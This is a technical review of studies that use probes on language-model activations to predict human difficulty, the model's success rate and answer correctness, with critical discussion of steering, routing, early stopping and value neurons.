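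They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning strengthens the representation of human difficulty. But all the versions come from a single training run, and neighbouring versions are almost the same model, so dozens of versions are much weaker evidence than dozens of runs. The training problems also resemble the AMC far more than GSM8K, so the model may simply have adapted to that kind of problem.

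### The same signal in 21 languages

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, used GPT-5.1 to translate the AMC set into 20 other languages, including Italian and Swahili. They trained a probe on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested it on about 1,000 different problems, in the same language or another. The four models they probed had between one and eight billion parameters.

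In Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation was 0.82 within a language and 0.78 across languages, with the best layer chosen for each pair of languages. Probes worked best within a language at around layer 30 of 32, but transferred best to other languages at around layer 16. Civelli and colleagues describe two stages, with an early representation of difficulty that languages share and a later one that is specific to each language.

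The late stage adds very little accuracy. Moving a probe from its best late layer to the early one lowered the correlation within a language by only 0.014, whereas using the late layer across languages lowered it by 0.177. So the main change between the stages is that the representation of difficulty becomes more language-specific, and the estimate itself doesn't seem to improve much. In Qwen3-8B, the "late" layer that worked best within a language was only about layer 14 of 36.

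If a probe still works on translated problems, it doesn't depend on particular English words. But a translated problem has the same topic, much the same formulas and roughly the same length, and any of these could indicate which contest it came from.

### Effort, style or memory

A probe for human difficulty might detect the model's estimate of how much work a problem needs. It might instead detect the topic and style of hard competition problems, or a memory of where the problem appeared.

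The models may have memorised how hard these problems are, because the problems are all over the internet. Po-Shen Loh's *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty* rates every problem in those contests, and even a problem's number is a clue, since the last problems in an AMC paper are the hardest. However, a model with half a billion parameters has little room to memorise thousands of problems, and probes on such models do nearly as well as on the largest. Testing probes on problems written after the model's training would show whether the models rely on memory.

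The evidence for topic and style is stronger. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained probes on DeepMath, a collection of problems whose difficulty levels they describe as human annotations. The probes' predictions correlated with those levels at 0.85, 0.87 and 0.82 in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. After controlling for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, the correlations fell to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.43 for a reasoning model derived from the Qwen family and 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. This control may be too strict, because uncertainty about the first token could itself reflect difficulty. Even so, most of what the probes predict overlaps with these simpler properties.

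Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, trained ModernBERT, a small text model, to predict the difficulty levels experts assigned to problems, using only the text of each problem and its written solution. For most versions of the model, 85 to 95 per cent of predictions were within one level of the right one. With equal numbers of problems at each of six levels, exact accuracy was far lower on a different collection of problems, at 29 to 37 per cent, which suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to particular contests. Because ModernBERT also saw the solutions, its results are not a question-only baseline.

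Two kinds of problem would help to separate these explanations. The first is hard for students but trivial for the model. An HMMT problem in the AMC set asks how many different resistances one can make by combining 24 one-ohm resistors. Only 1.4 per cent of entrants solved it, and its score is 0.58. But the answer, 1,015,080,877, belongs to a sequence in a public encyclopedia of integer sequences, so a model that has memorized the entry needs almost no computation to answer. If a probe still predicted high difficulty in such a model, it would be tracking human difficulty or contest style rather than the computation this model needs.

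In practice, how hard a problem is for people can differ from how hard it is for models. Helzerman and colleagues gave six models 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate contest. Experts' difficulty ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, but the models' accuracy hardly changed from one rating to the next. These were fairly weak models, such as GPT-4o mini, and the problems covered only three difficulty levels. On problems like these, a probe that predicts human difficulty very well could be almost useless for predicting the model's own success rate.

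The other useful kind is an easy problem that looks hard. For example, "Let $S$ denote the set of positive integers $n$ satisfying $n^2 < 10$. Determine the sum of the elements of $S$" sounds like a contest problem, but the answer is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A probe should score this problem low if it measures effort and high if it measures style.

An even better test would use pairs of problems with nearly the same wording but very different difficulty. In one HMMT problem, entrants had to find the smallest positive integer whose divisors can be split into three sets with equal sums. The answer is 120, and 5.5 per cent of entrants found it. If we change "three" to "two", the answer is 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and most people could find it by trying small numbers. If the probe's predicted difficulty fell sharply after this change, that would be good evidence that the activations encode an estimate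 of the effort required. If it barely moved, topic and style would be the better explanation. Neither Lugoloobi and Russell nor Civelli and colleagues report a test of this kind, so their correlations are compatible with both explanations.

### Steering and attention heads

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the direction of its AMC probe while it solved the 500 MATH test problems. Pushing towards "easy" made responses shorter and contain more Python code, and it improved accuracy at every difficulty level. Pushing towards "hard" made responses longer and mostly less accurate, although the smallest push improved accuracy on hard questions.

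If the model used this direction to set its effort, pushing it towards "hard" should produce longer and more careful work. But the extra length seems to have come partly from the model getting stuck. In the example that Lugoloobi and Russell print, the model repeats a single word until it runs out of space, both without steering and with a strong push towards "hard". With a strong push towards "easy", it writes some code and reaches the correct answer. Steering clearly affects the output, but it may do so by making code more likely or repetition less likely. They report no comparison with random directions of the same size, and they steered only this small model.

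Lee and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce the signal. An attention module consists of several heads that work separately. For head $i$, they measured the contribution $z_i$ that it makes along the probe's direction $v$, and compared hard problems (level 9) with easy ones (level 3):

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hard}}\!\left[\frac{z_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{easy}}\!\left[\frac{z_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}\right].$$

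In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, $\Delta_i$ was negative for heads 10 to 13 (the "easy" heads) and positive for heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 (the "hard" heads). Lee and colleagues then reduced the output of the easy heads to a tenth and doubled that of the hard heads. This raised the average predicted difficulty of level 3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8, and the reverse change lowered it to 1.6.

This result is close to circular, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the probe and then measured the effect with the same probe. A later experiment in the paper avoids this circularity by choosing heads on one set of problems and measuring the effect on another, with a newly trained probe. In Qwen, the change meant to lower predicted difficulty lowered it by 0.14, but the same change to random heads lowered it by 0.37. The change meant to raise predicted difficulty lowered it slightly.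 Across three models and both directions, changing the chosen heads worked clearly better than changing both random heads and heads of similar strength in only two of six cases, both of them attempts to lower predicted difficulty.

The effects on behaviour were also inconsistent. In the first experiment, raising the probe's difficulty estimate for level 3 problems shortened Qwen's answers by 14 per cent, which Lee and colleagues interpret as giving up early. In the later experiment, the same kind of change lengthened Llama's answers by 267 tokens on average. The heads influence how much these models write, but it is much less certain that they do so by representing difficulty.

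### Choosing the number of samples

*Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe to avoid generating more answers than a problem needs. The probe is trained on feed-forward neurons whose average activation differs between easy and hard MATH problems. If a problem's predicted difficulty is below the dataset average, the model answers once. Otherwise it generates answers in batches of up to five until more than half agree. The usual alternative is to take the majority of 40 answers for every problem.

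On 500 MATH problems, Gemma3-4B needed an average of 5.2 answers instead of 40, a reduction of 87 per cent, and its accuracy was 70.0 per cent compared with 67.6 per cent. Some of the saving probably comes from a looser stopping rule rather than from the probe, because two of the rival methods kept sampling until 95 per cent of answers agreed. Yoon and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

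Using difficulty in this way has limits on harder problems. On the thirty problems of the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B generated an average of 24.7 answers per problem, or 741 in total, and solved five problems, the same number as with 40 answers each. No problem could receive more than 40 answers, so the five it solved used at most 200, and at least 73 per cent of the answers went to problems it got wrong.

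## The model's chance of success before it answers

A problem that most students get wrong may be easy for a model, so deciding how much computation the model needs requires knowing the probability that it will answer correctly, called its success rate. Linear probes can predict success rates before the model writes anything, but less accurately than they predict human difficulty. On the AMC set, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the probes' predictions correlated at 0.40 to 0.64 with models' success rates and at 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty.

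### Sampling and counting

A success rate depends on how the model produces its answers as well as on the model and the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues write it as

$$s(\pi, q) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\mathbb{1}[a = y^*]\big],$$

where $q$ is the question, $y^*$ is the correct answer and $\pi$ is the model together with its settings. One setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature 1 it picks each token with the probability it has computed. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding.

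The token limit can matter even more. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested two small reasoning models on MATH problems, leaving out those that a model could solve almost immediately. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Ministral-3 went from solving none of the problems to solving 79 per cent, while Gemma-4 stayed between 10 and 12 per cent.

Researchers may also count success by whether a single answer, the most common of several answers, or any of several answers is correct. The table compares these measures for two invented problems, each with a single-answer success rate of 0.4. The model's wrong answers are spread evenly over six possibilities on the first problem and are all the same on the second.

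| What counts as success | Six different wrong answers | One wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer is correct | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The most common of 5 is correct (ties broken at random) | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| The most common of a very large number is correct | 1 | 0 |
| At least one of 5 is correct | 0.92 | 0.92 |

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) gives the general rule that, with enough samples, a majority vote is right if the correct answer is more probable than every other answer, and wrong if some other answer is more probable. Greedy decoding follows the same rule when each answer is a single token. A greedy answer can therefore be right even when nearly all sampled answers to the same question are wrong, as Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) point out in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*.

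These differences are large in practice. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports results for three models that each gave 16 responses to each of 150 questions. The majority answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time, but at least one response was right 87.7 per cent of the time. A probe for one kind of success can therefore mislead when used for another. For example, the formula for the value of another attempt uses the success rate of a single attempt, which a probe trained on majority answers doesn't predict.

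### Training a model to predict its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic defined P(IK), short for "probability that I know", as the fraction of a model's answers at temperature 1 that are correct. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this fraction from the question alone.

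Unlike probing, this training changed the whole model, including its activations. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that it already encoded that prediction before this training.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters and trained only on trivia, had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on GSM8K word problems and 0.61 on completing stories. Adding arithmetic, code and stories to the training raised its AUROC on GSM8K to 0.75. The probabilities transferred less well than the rankings. On GSM8K, the model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident, and the one trained on all four tasks was overconfident.

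The predictions did respond to information that should help the model. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18 per cent. It rose to 78 per cent when they put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also compares two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Each model's P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was about six percentage points higher on questions that only it answered correctly than on questions that only the other did. This is evidence that P(IK) reflects information specific to each model, but the difference is small. In one of two comparisons, a predictor built from the other model's weights did as well as one built from the model's own.

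Success can also be poor evidence of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picked numbers at random would have a high P(IK).

### A direction fitted to trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for the same information in frozen models. They used six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded activations at the end of each question. Their probe is the difference between the average activation before right answers and the average before wrong ones:

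$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. They chose a layer for each model using 10,000 trivia questions, fitted the direction to other trivia questions, and then tested it on five other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a predictor on embeddings of the question text, which are lists of numbers from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

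| Test questions | Direction in activations | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| When a notable person was born | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Who won an Olympic gold medal | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text predictor was better than the direction for five of the six models, so the activations were not needed to predict success on familiar kinds of question. On the next four sets, the direction was better in 23 of 24 comparisons. Some of this advantage may come from the method rather than the activations, because the direction is a difference of two averages, which is less likely to overfit to trivia questions than the regression Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used on the text.

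The trivia direction does poorly on mathematical word problems but works well for questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" Activations do contain some information about success on word problems. A classifier based on a direction fitted to GSM8K had an accuracy of 65 to 67 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for the trivia direction. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K and got AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.78 for most of their models.

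The two studies also measured different kinds of success on GSM8K. In the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, models solved 11 to 44 per cent of the problems, and a Qwen model with seven billion parameters solved 36 per cent. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters solved 69 per cent. The most likely reason for the gap is that the earlier study's prompts led models to answer without writing out any working.

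The threshold between predicted success and failure often did not transfer well, even where the ranking did. On questions about cities, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 for Ministral 8B. But with a threshold set on trivia questions, its accuracy was 50 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a direction and threshold fitted to cities. Anyone using such a probe on a new kind of question would need some labelled examples of that kind to convert its scores into usable probabilities.

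Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. Scores were lower before these replies than before wrong answers, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also represents confidence. This is plausible, but they had counted "I don't know" as wrong when they fitted the direction, so some of the gap in scores could reflect that the model was about to decline. Refitting the direction without those replies would show how much. Some wrong answers also had high scores, and one of the highest-scoring gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

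### Success and human difficulty in the same activations

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes for human difficulty and for success rate on the same AMC problems. The table gives Spearman correlations for these probes and for TF-IDF, the weighted word count. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for reasoning effort.

| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
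|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word count | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate, word count | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

They conclude that human difficulty is easier to decode than the model's own success, and that success becomes harder to decode as reasoning effort rises. Both conclusions depend partly on the labels. Human difficulty scores differ greatly between contests, which makes them easier to rank. Success rates from five rollouts are noisy and can take only six values, so many problems share the same label.

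Identical labels limit how high a Spearman correlation can be. Suppose a model always solves a fraction $f$ of the problems and never solves the rest. If a probe ranks every solved problem above every unsolved one and its predictions have no ties, its correlation on a large test set is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3f(1-f)}.$$

GPT-OSS-20B solves 60 per cent of the AMC problems at low effort and 84 per cent at high effort. The limit therefore falls by about a quarter, from 0.85 to 0.64, while the measured correlation falls by about a third, from 0.58 to 0.40. The real limits are probably higher, because some problems have labels between 0 and 1. Still, much of the decline in the measured correlation could come from the model solving most of the problems every time.

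The word count supports this explanation. Its correlation with success also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, even though it uses no activations. Human difficulty remained almost equally easy to decode at every setting. The outcomes to predict probably changed more than the information in the activations did.

The success probes predict something other than human difficulty. The correlation between their predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to 0.45 at high effort, and at every setting they predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty scores did. We would expect the same of any predictor trained on the model's own results, so these results don't settle whether the information is specific to the model's activations.

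GPT-OSS-20B writes longer outputs for problems that people find harder, especially at higher effort settings. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this as output length tracking human difficulty rather than the model's risk of failure. But its outputs also get longer as its success rate falls, so the pattern fits either explanation. One could separate the two by comparing problems that the model solves equally often but that differ in difficulty for people.

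For the two Qwen mathematics models, how success was counted made little difference on MATH. The smaller model's probe had an AUROC of 0.84 for both greedy answers and the majority of five, and the larger model's had 0.83 and 0.85. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where success meant that at least one of five programs passed the tests, AUROC ranged from 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort to 0.91 for a Qwen coding model. The word count reached 0.86 for that coding model, which means that much of its success could be predicted from vocabulary.

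*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) found a similar AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether Qwen3-4B's first attempts at 444 LiveCodeBench problems would succeed. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from the activations lowered the AUROC only to 0.84, and prompt length alone gave 0.66. However, prompt length is a weak control, given how well word counts predicted success for similar models. Di Cicco also let the model try to repair failed programs up to four times, using the error messages. Only 20 of 266 failures were repaired, so for this model a low predicted chance of success was rarely a reason to keep trying.

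### Does more reasoning make success harder to predict?

As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent. The AUROC of Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes, averaged over three problem sets, fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but it didn't fall on MATH. These figures therefore don't show that the model became less predictable as it improved.

| Test problems | Low | Medium | High |
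|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Average of these three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC (2,975), not in the average | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The thirty AIME problems account for about four fifths of the fall in the average. At high effort the model failed only two of them, so a different score for one of those two could change the AUROC by up to 0.5.

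A non-linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, which Lugoloobi and colleagues take as a sign that the information is still present in a form that linear probes miss. This result also depends on the AIME, where the non-linear probe scored 0.86. On MATH and GSM8K, it did worse than the linear probe.

The AMC results are better evidence of a real decline, because they include several hundred failures at every setting. Elsewhere, a shortage of failures could still explain part of the decline, because it makes a probe harder to train as well as to test. The AIME probe for high effort had 598 training problems, and the model probably failed only about 22 of them.

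Noisy labels could lower all the scores, but they are a weaker explanation for the decline because Lugoloobi and colleagues used five rollouts at every effort setting. The labels are noisiest on problems where the majority of rollouts could easily be either correct or incorrect, so noise would explain the decline only if there were more such problems at high effort.

Better labels help somewhat. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained probes on the fraction of wrong answers among ten samples instead of on a single greedy answer. On questions about short passages, this raised the AUROC for five small models by 0.005 to 0.05.

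Another explanation is that the outcome is settled during the reasoning, so the activations beforehand can't fully determine it. Success may depend on luck, because the model picks tokens at random and may or may not find the right approach. Or it may depend on the problem in a way that becomes apparent only once the model has done some of the work.

Bulut analysed 128 MATH problems that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, had attempted 256 times each. Predicting whether each attempt would succeed from the model's success rate on the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.98, so luck played only a small part. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe on MATH for the same model, and it scored 0.74. They used different problems and predicted whether the majority answer was correct, so the figures are not strictly comparable,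 but such a large gap suggests that the probe missed much of what made problems hard for this model.

The same model's results are also evidence that rare failures can't be the whole explanation. It solved 91.4 per cent of MATH problems, the same share as GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, but the probe for GPT-OSS-20B scored about 0.85.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives more direct evidence about when models settle on an answer. It used probes on activations from just before a model began reasoning to predict which of two answers the model would give afterward. For five small models, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.99 on spotting anachronisms, where reasoning helped little on average, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where it helped most. Within logical deduction, however, the model whose accuracy improved most with reasoning,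 Gemma 2 9B (by 24 points), was also the easiest to predict.

Predicting an answer is also different from predicting success. In one experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model was right 2 per cent of the time when it had to answer immediately and 99 per cent of the time after it had finished reasoning. The answer clearly emerged during the reasoning, but anyone who knew the 99 per cent figure could have confidently predicted success beforehand. Dependence on reasoning makes success hard to predict only if the outcome varies between problems or attempts.

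Activations recorded after an answer contain more information about whether it is right than those recorded before it, according to Miftakhova and Zaytsev and to *HARISSA* (2026). Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that the best methods that use the answer had a larger advantage on questions that require combining several facts than on questions about a single passage.

*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear classifiers separated solved from unsolved competition problems with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, using only the activation at the last token of the question. The four models tested included GPT-OSS-20B. This result seems to contradict the idea that success is hard to predict for reasoning models. However, the researchers mixed problems from several contests and balanced the numbers of solved and unsolved problems. If the unsolved problems came mostly from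 the hardest contests, a classifier could score highly just by telling the contests apart. Zhang and colleagues warn that the signal may partly reflect question difficulty.

### Choosing a model by predicted success

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to decide which of five options should answer each question. The options were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort settings. For question $x$, their router picks the option $i$ with the highest

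$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda \hat{c}_i,$$

where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the probability of success that a probe for that option predicts, $\hat{c}_i$ is the option's average cost on training questions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Each option gives the most common of five answers. The table shows results on MATH at a cloud provider's prices.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
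|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router, $\lambda = 0.10$ | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, $\lambda = 0$ | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of which options succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

With $\lambda = 0.10$, the router matched the accuracy of high effort at about 70 per cent lower cost. But most of this saving is available without any probe, because always using medium effort costs even less and is only 0.7 points less accurate. In a separate test, the probes chose only between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and medium effort, and the router matched the accuracy of medium effort at a 17 per cent lower cost. This smaller saving is probably a better indication of what the probes contribute. On GSM8K, the router did no better than always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was slightly cheaper.

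Routing helped more on the AIME 2025, where the cheaper options were much less accurate. The router solved 28 of the 30 problems, as many as high effort alone, and sent about half of them to cheaper options. Lugoloobi and colleagues give the saving as 37 per cent, but the costs they report, $1.15 with the router and $1.75 with high effort alone, work out to 34 per cent. They varied $\lambda$ on the test problems and reported points along the resulting curve, so someone who had to choose $\lambda$ in advance might save less.

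The router weighs predicted success against cost, but the probes supply only the predicted success. The experimenters supply the whole cost term. They choose $\lambda$ and use the same $\hat{c}_i$ for every question, even though some questions need far longer answers than others. Effective routing is therefore no evidence that the activations represent how much computation an answer will take.

Low and high effort use the same model with different amounts of reasoning, so the predicted success at high effort minus the predicted success at low effort estimates the gain from more reasoning. Suppose high effort has a scaled cost of 1, low effort has a scaled cost of 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. High effort is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.09. If each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the difference has a standard deviation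 of 0.14, which is larger than the 0.09 improvement the router needs to detect. The AUROC of each probe doesn't measure how accurate this difference is.

A single prediction of success with reasoning can't show how much the reasoning helps. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict whether a model would solve a problem by reasoning step by step, using activations from before it began. The networks were 60 to 76 per cent accurate on data with equal numbers of successes and failures. The researchers also had the models answer without reasoning. Of the olympiad problems in the Mistral-7B data, the model solved 28 per cent only with reasoning and 22 per cent both with and without it. A perfect predictor of success with reasoning would give both groups the same high score, although only the first group needed the reasoning.

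## Correctness signals while the model is reasoning

Before a model starts writing, a probe can only predict how an attempt will go. Once the model is reasoning, each new token has its own activations, so a probe can track the attempt as it unfolds. It can predict whether the model's current answer is correct or whether its final answer will be. These may differ in the middle of a trace, but they are the same at the end, when no reasoning remains that could change the answer. Which one a probe predicts depends on its training labels and on where in the trace its activations come from.

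### Judging an answer the model has just written

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied current correctness. They collected traces from six open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and split each trace into passages wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each passage and compared it with the correct one. They then trained probes to predict whether a passage's answer was right from the last layer's activation at the end of the passage. They tried linear probes and small MLPs for each of the 24 combinations of six models and four problem sets, and chose a linear probe for 15 of them.

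For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on the AIME and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. On MATH, the probe was 80 per cent accurate, only about ten percentage points better than always predicting "correct". In the training traces, 77 per cent of the answers were correct, and the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report imply a share of about 70 per cent in the test traces. Those figures also imply that the probe recognised only about 62 per cent of the wrong answers.

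The expected calibration error was below 0.10 for 18 of the 24 combinations and never above 0.14. But a probe can have a low calibration error and still be nearly useless for finding mistakes. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the calibration error was 0.03, yet the probe classified almost every answer as correct. Its accuracy was 83 per cent, about the same as if it had always predicted "correct".

Calibration also transferred less well than ranking. When Zhang and colleagues tested the Llama model's MATH probe on the AIME, its AUROC was 0.76, only slightly lower than that of a probe trained on AIME problems. But its calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. This is probably because only 35 per cent of the model's answers in the AIME training traces were correct, so a probe trained on MATH overestimates how often the answers are right. A system that used the MATH probe's probabilities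 to decide when to stop reasoning on AIME problems would often stop at a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on activations from the middle of a passage, before the model had finished writing the answer. The probe predicted whether the next answer would be correct, which is correctness after a little more work rather than current or final correctness. Accuracy rose from about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a passage to about 69 per cent halfway through and a peak of about 79 per cent near the end. Zhang and colleagues conclude that activations contain information about the correctness of future answers.

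The evidence for this is fairly weak. The Llama model's traces contain about six answers per problem, and many passages probably recheck an earlier answer. A probe could detect whether that earlier answer was correct and predict the same result for the next one. Testing only the first passage of each trace would remove this problem. The early accuracies are also lower than the roughly 70 per cent achieved by always predicting "correct", although accuracy is a poor measure here and AUROC also rose towards the end of a passage.

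A probe did much worse on an ordinary chat model from the same family. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training on long reasoning traces makes a model better at verifying its own answers. This is plausible, but the chat model's probe also had much less training data. The chat model gave one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe.

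### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues then used the Llama model's probe to end its reasoning early. They stopped the model at the first answer whose predicted probability of being correct exceeded a threshold.

| Stopping rule on 500 MATH problems | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | – |
| Stop above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

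With the 24 per cent saving, the model solved two fewer problems out of 500. Stopping at a probe threshold of 0.8 gave an accuracy of 87.4 per cent, compared with about 82.5 per cent for stopping after a fixed number of answers, which used a similar number of tokens. The fixed-number rule is easy to beat because it treats every problem alike. A better comparison would be to stop once the model has given the same answer twice, which requires no activations. The experiment shortened traces that the model had already finished, so a practical system would still need a way to recognise answers as the model writes them.

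Stopping once an answer is nearly certain saves computation without an estimate of the gain from more reasoning, because such an answer has little room for improvement. Below the confidence threshold, the model always continues, whether or not more reasoning could fix the answer. Measuring the gain from continuing there requires paired runs from the same point, one that stops and one that continues.

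Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "encode a notion of correctness yet fail to exploit it". The first claim is well supported, in the sense that a simple probe can decode some information about correctness, but the second doesn't follow from the experiment. The token savings show that a probe could have stopped the model earlier with little or no loss of accuracy, but the model may have had no incentive to stop. The Llama model learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, and this training rewards matching those traces rather than saving tokens. If using more tokens carries no penalty, another check is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of improving the answer.

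It is also unclear whether the model could have used what the probe found. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, and it used the output of the last layer, which affects only the choice of the next token because later tokens cannot attend to it. Later tokens can attend to information from earlier layers, which may well include what the probe found. But showing that the model does not use this information, or uses it for something else, would require interventions such as ablation.

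### Forecasts that change as the model reasons

Reinforcement learning has a standard name for the expected reward from a given point onwards, which is the state value. If a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the state value of a partial trace is simply its final correctness. The temporal-difference error is the change in this forecast from one step to the next:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

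where $V(s_t)$ is the forecast after step $t$. At the end, the actual reward replaces the next forecast. Suppose the forecast is 0.4 at first, rises to 0.5 and then 0.9, and the answer turns out to be correct. The errors are +0.1, +0.4 and +0.1. They add up to 0.6, the difference between the reward and the first forecast. If the forecasts are as good as possible, the errors average zero, because any predictable rise would already be part of the forecast.

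State value and temporal-difference error both differ from the value of computation. If a model can never answer a problem immediately but always solves it after ten steps of work, the state value is 1 from the start and every temporal-difference error is 0, because nothing unexpected happens. But current correctness is 0 until the work is done, so the gain from finishing is 1, the largest possible.

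Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained small MLP probes to predict state value from activations throughout a response. They minimised the squared temporal-difference errors, so each prediction was trained to match the next one, and only the last was trained directly on whether the answer was correct. The probes therefore predict final correctness. Most of the tests used the prediction at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so in those tests the probes predict success in advance, as other probes do.

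Xu and colleagues tested whether this information is spread across an activation or concentrated in a few of its numbers. They ranked the numbers by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUROC stayed roughly the same with only about 1 per cent of the numbers left. They call the remaining numbers "value neurons".

The predictions were only modestly accurate. Across four small models and two problem sets, the average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. The 0.67 may overstate the method's accuracy, because it uses the best-performing share of neurons in each case. For the smallest model, question length predicted better on both sets. The neurons also came from layers 2 to 4, near the start of the model, so they may reflect simple features of the question more than an assessment of how to solve it. The AUROC was mostly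 above 0.8 when measured at the end of a finished response, after the model had already given its answer.

The neurons overlapped strongly across problem sets. For example, in one layer, more than 60 per cent of the neurons in the top 1 per cent for either GSM8K or ARC, a set of science questions, were in the top 1 per cent for both. This suggests that the same few neurons matter for different tasks. But Xu and colleagues list the same random seed for every probe, so some of the overlap could come from identical starting weights.

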